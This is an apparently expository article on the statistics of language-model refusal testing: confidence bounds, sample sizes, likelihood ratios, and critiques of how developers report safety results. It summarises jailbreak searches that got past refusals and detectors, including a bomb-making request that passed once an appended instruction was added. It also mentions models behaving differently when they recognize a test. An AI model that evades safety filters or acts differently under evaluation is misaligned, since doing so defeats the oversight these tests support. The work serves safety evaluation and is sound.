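Another approach drops the worst-case guarantee and bounds the average over a precisely defined distribution of prompts. Lumos is a programming language in which a tester describes a family of prompts and how likely each one is. The program draws independent prompts from the family, sends them to the model and calculates a confidence interval from the scores, usually with the Clopper-Pearson method.

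A Lumos program builds each prompt from a graph, which is a set of items with links between related ones. In a test of refusals in conversation, for example, the items can be harmful questions, with links between those similar in meaning. The program picks a question at random, then follows links to a second and a third. The model sees the whole conversation each time, and the trial counts as a success only if all three responses are safe. Another version moves to a question less similar to the harmful goal after a refusal and to a more similar one after a harmful response. Each conversation is one trial, so its questions can depend on earlier responses and the trials remain independent.

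The draws from a Lumos program are independent by design, whereas many hand-written lists contain related prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues require that the judge and other tools carry nothing over between trials and do not change during the test.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about images, Llava 1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B, on simulated driving scenes. They used 200 scenes to compute each 95 percent interval for the probability of a correct answer.

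| Task | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

The correct answer to the question about right turns in rain was always yes, so Qwen2-VL's mistake was to reject turns that were possible. Answering yes every time would have scored 100 percent. Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's result a critical safety risk, but Llava's result in clear weather is more worrying. In one example, Llava's answer was to drive on although a barrier stood in front of the vehicle.

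These intervals bound the average over the programmed scenes, which may include types of scene where the model nearly always fails. The same is true of refusals. A simple Lumos program could choose one of the five wordings at random for each of the 20 places. If the model refused all 520 prompts sampled from this program, the upper bound on its average failure rate over all 95 trillion versions would be 0.57 percent. Within that bound, it could still fail every time on about 547 billion of them. A smoothing certificate with a radius of two would cover every version within that radius, but that is at most 3,121 versions.

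Chaudhary and colleagues describe black-box statistical certification as the strongest guarantee attainable for real deployments. This is reasonable if it refers to averages over a large and varied family of prompts, but Chen and colleagues' certificates give stronger guarantees in a small neighborhood of one prompt. The Lumos guarantee also covers only the prompts the program can produce.

One of the Lumos experiments comes closer to a limit on p(x). Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with Beaver, a program that calculates guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that a model's response to one prompt will satisfy a rule, over every response the model could give. The rule was that the model must not reveal a private email address. Beaver requires a rule that stays broken once a response breaks it, and this rule qualifies because later text cannot take back an address that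 has already appeared. Harmful help is much harder to define in a form that a program can check fragment by fragment.

The test used ten requests based on Enron emails, each paired with 50 randomly generated introductions urging the model to reveal private data. Averaged over the ten requests, the interval for the probability of keeping the address private was 39 to 90 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and 52 to 76 percent for Qwen 3 4B. When Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one response per prompt at the models' default settings, the interval was 94 to 99 percent for both. The default settings make unlikely responses rarer, so the higher figures may be accurate for a product that fixes those settings. They do not apply if users can change the settings.

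The averages may also hide large differences between requests. With 50 prompts per request, the statistical method in this experiment produces intervals about 40 percentage points wide or more, unless they reach 0 or 100 percent. Qwen's average interval is only 24 points wide, which suggests that the model protected the address almost always for some of the ten requests and almost never for others.

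### What a search for failures can show

Testers can also search for failures directly, using each response to decide which prompt to try next. One harmful response proves that the model can fail, however unusual the prompt is. To show that p(x) exceeds a threshold, the tester can send the same prompt repeatedly. If three of ten new responses are harmful, the 95 percent lower bound on p(x) is 8.7 percent. The tester can then reject, at that confidence level, any claim that p(x) is at most 5 percent for every prompt in a set that includes this one.

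A search that finds no failure proves much less than one that does, because a failure may lie outside the cases searched. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works.

Chen and colleagues showed how much the outcome can depend on the search. They tested Llama 3 8B with a filter for unnatural text on 50 harmful requests. A search that took the filter into account got past the refusals on 88 percent of the requests within 100 steps and 99.3 percent within 500. A search that ignored the filter succeeded on only 8 percent within 100 steps, so someone using only that search might have concluded that the system was about 92 percent robust. The judge counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so some of these responses may not have been harmful, but this affects all the searches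 and the differences between them are large.

The value of a search that finds no failures depends on how often it would have found one if one existed. Suppose a tester is 90 percent sure that some prompt can make the model give a particular kind of harmful help. If the search finds such prompts 99.3 percent of the time when they exist, finding none lowers that probability to 6 percent. If it finds them 8 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 89 percent.

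Nobody knows the search's success rate on a new model. A tester could estimate it by training failures into copies of the model and checking how many the search finds. The estimate would apply to the original model only if that model's own failures were about as hard to find as the planted ones.

Random edits make failed searches even harder to interpret, because they can make a failure harder to find without removing it. Chen and colleagues searched for added text that would get harmful requests past detectors with random edits. In every test with blanks or random fragments, the detectors still blocked at least 80 percent of the requests. Yet the researchers already knew that the detector with blanks labeled a request for bomb-making instructions as safe if an instruction not to answer followed it. This example is mild, because the added instruction arguably makes the request harmless, but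 it shows that the search could miss short, ordinary text that changed the detector's decision.

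## What a refusal test report may claim

Developers publish clean test results to persuade people that a model is safe. How much 520 refusals should change someone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a safe model is than an unsafe one to produce them.

### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur compares a failure rate that would be a concern, p, with an acceptable rate, q. If the trials are independent, n refusals in a row favor the lower rate by a factor of

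[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]^n.

Kaur sets q at half of p, because developers commonly claim that a new model has halved the failure rate of the old one.

| Failure rates compared | Chance of 520 refusals at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Factor in favor of the lower rate | Probability of the higher rate, if it started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.54% | 7.4% | 13.7 | 6.8% |
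| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 1.3 | 43.5% |

A test of 520 trials with no failures is strong evidence for a failure rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent, but almost no evidence for 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent. The factor by which a clean result favors the lower rate is approximately e raised to the difference between the numbers of failures expected at the two rates. At 1 and 0.5 percent, the expected numbers are 5.2 and 2.6, so the factor is about e^2.6. At 0.1 and 0.05 percent, they are 0.52 and 0.26, so the factor is only about e^0.26. A clean test is informative only if the tester had good reason to expect failures from an unsafe model.

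Choosing a lower acceptable rate hardly helps. Even a model that never fails is only 1.7 times as likely to produce 520 straight refusals as a model that fails 0.1 percent of the time.

Kaur also compares a clean test with a test that finds one failure, and concludes that the clean test is the stronger evidence when the higher rate is above 0.13 percent. This is less surprising given that one failure counts against the model only if the higher rate is below about 0.27 percent. A model with a 1 percent failure rate, for example, would usually fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure favors 0.5 percent over 1 percent by a factor of 6.8. The clean test therefore outweighs an unfavorable result only when the higher rate is between 0.13 and 0.27 percent. One reproduced failure is enough to show that the model can give the harmful help, but Kaur notes that a clean test provides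 almost no evidence either way on whether it ever can.

### Sample sizes for different claims

Kaur uses these formulas to make a table of how many independent refusals each claim needs. Recalculating the 16 sample sizes gives the same values.

| Claim after a clean test | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has some 95% upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
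| The result favors half this rate by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The result favors half this rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The result favors half this rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 520 refusals support every claim in the 1 percent column except the last. In the other columns they support only an upper bound, which is still 0.57 percent. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the practical limit, so even a 2 to 1 result is unattainable at 0.001 percent.

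The columns make more sense as failure rates that someone wants to rule out than as the rates of different categories of harm, which is how Kaur describes them. A tester doesn't know a category's failure rate before testing it. A developer who picks 1 percent can report that 520 refusals favor the safer model by almost 14 to 1, while a critic who picks 0.01 percent gets 1.03 to 1 from the same data. A test report therefore has to justify the rate it uses by the seriousness of the harm and the number of requests the model will receive.

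Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the laboratory of a security company. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, so anyone can check the table. The failure rates Kaur assumes for current models are less certain, and Kaur calls them "defensible rather than authoritative".

The same formula applies to a red-team campaign, in which an expert adapts each prompt to the last reply. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. Its failure would then favor the acceptable model by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. An ordinary test comparing compliance rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent would need about 4,400 refusals to match that. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure would favor the acceptable model by only 1.5 to 1. A developer who reports a failed campaign should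 therefore give both success rates. The tester can measure the rate for unsafe models by running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate.

### What a wrong release costs

A 10 to 1 result may be enough for one decision and far too little for another. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when

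probability that it is unsafe × L ≤ probability that it is acceptable.

If a regulator considers a wrong release L times as bad as a needless delay, the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1 to L. For a regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds, the test results must be 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. This takes 915 refusals with no failures when the unsafe model's failure rate is 1 percent and the acceptable model's is 0.5 percent, so 520 are not enough.

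The number of prompts needed also depends on the regulator's starting belief. If earlier evidence had already reduced the probability of the higher rate to 10 percent, 478 refusals would be enough, but a regulator who started at 90 percent would need 1,351. Making a wrong release ten times as costly adds about 457 prompts, whereas making both failure rates ten times lower multiplies the required number by ten. People who disagree about costs or starting beliefs may therefore still agree on a feasible test, but a strict enough failure rate makes the test infeasible for all of them.

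The rule is hard to apply when the two rates are close. In a million harmful requests, a model with a 0.1 percent failure rate fails about 1,000 times and one with a 0.05 percent rate about 500 times. Calling the first a disaster and the second acceptable would be odd. The rule works better if the acceptable rate is far lower, say one in a million. A 100 to 1 result against 0.1 percent then takes about 4,600 refusals instead of 9,204.

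### Bounding one model and comparing two

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. If two models have failure rates of 1 and 0.5 percent and each is tested on 520 prompts, the expected difference is 2.6 failures, but the observed difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.8. The better model will therefore often fail as many times as the other, or more.

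Kaur calculates the power of eight public test sets to detect this improvement. The power ranges from 14.9 percent for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3 percent for SafetyBench, with 2,100. These figures describe only the effect of sample size, since XSTest measures refusals of harmless requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Seven of the eight sets still have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1 percent rate.

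To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a test needs 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 if it also has to detect a change for the worse. Detecting a drop from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent takes about 37,000 prompts per model, even if the test only looks for improvement. If two models both refuse all 520 requests in a test, the 95 percent upper bound on each model's failure rate is 0.57 percent, and the test gives no evidence that the newer model is safer.

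### What developers publish

An upper bound on the failure rate cannot be calculated from a score without the number of responses. Anthropic's score of 99.53 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai could come from four failures in 850 responses or 40 in 8,500. If the responses were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.07 percent in the first case and 0.61 percent in the second. The count matters even more for a perfect score, such as Claude Opus 5's on child safety requests, because the bound then depends entirely on the count.

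An error margin can partly replace the number of responses. For Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76 percent, plus or minus 0.29 points, on harmful single-message requests in English. If this is a 95 percent margin from the textbook formula, it implies about 5,600 independent responses and an upper bound of about 1.5 percent on the failure rate. If the margin is one standard error, it implies about 1,500 responses and a bound of 1.7 percent.

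Anthropic also reported separate results for the model's standard and extended thinking modes, with margins of 0.46 and 0.36 points. On the first reading, each margin implies about 2,800 responses, so Anthropic may have sent the same prompts in both modes. In that case, the combined score covers only about 2,800 different prompts, and its margin could be as wide as 0.41 points if the two modes tend to fail on the same prompts.

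Newer cards contain many comparisons. In its summary of results for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic attributes the model's slightly lower harmless response rate mainly to requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. These details are useful because an overall average would hide them, but they don't put an upper bound on the failure rate in any category.

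OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as responding more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from human red-teaming. That description would fit a fall in the failure rate from 10 to 5 percent or from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. Because the requests were selected for being challenging, their mix also differs from that in ordinary use, so even an exact failure rate on them would not be the failure rate in use.

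For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the StrongREJECT examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. This makes differences between models easier to see, but the score doesn't measure how the model performs on the original set or on real requests. Suppose a developer drops 400 of 500 prompts and the new model fails on five of the remaining 100. Its failure rate is 5 percent on the filtered set. The rate on the full set would be 1 percent if the model still refused the other 400, but nobody has tested it on them.

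Changes made after a test also limit what the result covers. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance. Under Littlewood's rule for repaired software, refusals recorded before the adjustment would not count toward a bound for the released versions.

Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result in them included exact counts of both failures and trials, and none included the information needed to correct for related prompts. The review is preliminary and covers documents from 2023 to 2025, so it does not show how often the 2026 cards omit these details.

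A report should also state whether its margin of error covers only the benchmark's fixed items or the wider population of similar items, a distinction NIST draws. If a model refuses all ten attempts at each of 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is ten times higher for the wider population than for the fixed items.

### Scores that measure different things

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They give the example of a study in which Huang and colleagues got past Llama 2's refusals 89 percent of the time with one method and 31 percent with another. The researchers collected 392 responses to each request for the first method and scored the most promising one, but scored a single response for the second. If each response had a 1 percent chance of being harmful, a set of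 392 would include at least one harmful response 98 percent of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a very high temperature. At least one response counted as harmful for 83 percent of the requests. The best of 17 specialized methods scored 88 percent in an earlier study, which used a different judge.

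Developers can make a failure rate look lower by requiring more harmful responses before a prompt counts as failed. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 10 percent of the time on every prompt, and a tester samples five responses per prompt. If one harmful response is enough to count a prompt as failed, the failure rate is 41 percent. If at least three must be harmful, it is 0.9 percent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how choices about attempts and aggregation change the conclusions within a single benchmark.

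The prompts may also fail to represent the harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from the earlier study, which reported success rates above 80 percent in that category. They found that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. In a clean test, such prompts make the bound look tighter than it is. If 100 of the 520 requests were harmless, only 420 refusals would count, and the bound would rise to 0.71 percent.

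Changes to the test can cause differences between successive system cards too. According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 8*, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. If models do worse in a new category, the average score falls even if their other responses stay the same. A fair comparison requires running the old model on the new test.

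### When a score becomes a grade

MLCommons, an industry consortium, condenses the results of its safety benchmark into grades. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced version 1.0 of that benchmark. A grade is easier for a buyer to use than a confidence interval, but any cutoff on the observed rate hides sampling error.

Suppose a grade requires an observed failure rate below 0.1 percent in 10,000 independent trials, which allows at most nine failures. A model with a true rate of 0.12 percent would earn the grade 24 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.09 percent would miss it 41 percent of the time. A model with nine failures would qualify, but the upper bound on its true rate would be 0.157 percent. If the grade is meant to certify a true rate below 0.1 percent, the cutoff should apply to the upper bound, which would allow at most four failures in 10,000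 trials.

Grades also depend on flaws in the benchmark, which confidence intervals don't measure. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of version 0.5 of MLCommons' benchmark found issues that could give users a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on the next version, yet many more failure modes emerged in the following months. A report should therefore give the benchmark's version and date with each grade, so that a buyer can look up the problems found since.

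### Stating the result of the 520 refusals

Kaur proposes a 22-field reporting template for each model and category of harm. The most important fields are the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between related prompts, and the claim that the result supports. Kaur also wants developers to register the categories, target rates and decision rule before testing, so that they cannot choose a convenient standard afterward.

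Laboratories already have the counts the template requires, but they probably don't have the data for every field, although Kaur says they do. For example, the template asks how often the testing procedure would find failures in an acceptable model, which Kaur elsewhere describes as hard to estimate. Developers could publish the counts first, without waiting to complete the rest.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, suggest listing the conclusions that each result does not support. Their study tested simulated faults, not refusals. They found no false detections in 20 components and reported an upper bound of 13.9 percent, below their preset limit of 20 percent. They warned against reading this result as a zero rate. The simulator ran about 3.5 million episodes, but they treated the component as the independent unit. They also kept cases with too little data separate from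 cases with no detected fault. A refusal tester could do the same with blank or garbled responses. If 30 of the 520 responses were unusable and the other 490 were refusals, those 490 would support a bound of 0.61 percent.

For a hand-written list of 520 requests, a correct statement would be:

> We sampled one response from [model version, system prompt, settings and filters] to each of the 520 listed prompts, and [judge] detected no refusal failures under [scoring rule]. With 95 percent confidence, the average chance of a detected failure on these prompts is at most 0.57 percent. This bound does not apply to other prompts.

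This statement holds even if the developer trained the model on the list, as long as the tester sampled the responses after the model was final and did not choose the model based on those responses. It also holds if the prompts are related, provided the responses are independent.

If the tester drew the prompts independently from a stated distribution that played no part in the model's development, the last two sentences can make a stronger claim:

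> With 95 percent confidence, the average rate of detected failures over [test distribution] is at most 0.57 percent, or about one in 174 responses. This result does not limit the failure rate on requests from other sources or on any particular wording.

The bound applies only to detected failures, and the bound on actual failures is higher if the judge misses some. Neither statement is a claim that the model is safe. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the count of 520 refusals is a descriptive claim, the bound is an inferential claim, and "safe enough to release" is an evaluative claim, which also depends on the harm and the consequences of error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar distinction for its alignment tests, noting that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

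### What monitoring after release can add

Once a model is in use, its developer can check whether a test result holds for real requests. Suppose the developer claims that the 0.57 percent bound also applies in use, then examines the responses to 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests from the first week. If 11 or more are refusal failures, the 95 percent lower bound on the failure rate in use is above 0.57 percent, and the developer should withdraw the claim. The cause might be an unrepresentative test, a judge that missed failures or a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

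Monitoring can also detect new problems, though only after some harm has occurred. If a new wording spreads and raises the failure rate from zero to 0.1 percent, a weekly sample of 1,000 harmful requests has a 63 percent chance of including at least one failure. On average, the first one appears in the second week. Until then, a service that receives 365 million harmful requests a year would have about 7,000 failures each week. A larger sample or an automatic monitor that checks every response would shorten the delay, but the monitor may miss the same unusual wordings that the model failed to refuse.

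The number of blocked requests does not measure the failure rate. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its products, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. The new ones would block 450, which could be 350 harmless and 100 harmful, or 450 harmless and none harmful. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to examine a sample of the requests that got through.

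A report should also state the unit behind any monitoring rate, such as sessions or requests. Anthropic said when it released Claude Fable 5 that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. If each session contained 20 independent requests, a rate of 5 percent per session would mean about 0.26 percent per request.

Developers already adjust their safeguards after release. OpenAI describes its approach for GPT-5.6 Sol as starting conservatively and improving the safeguards based on real-world use. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of deployment. Such a review would be more useful if the developer published in advance the sample size and the number of failures that would halt the rollout. Otherwise,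 a developer that found 11 failures in 1,000 requests could claim that its limit had always been 20.
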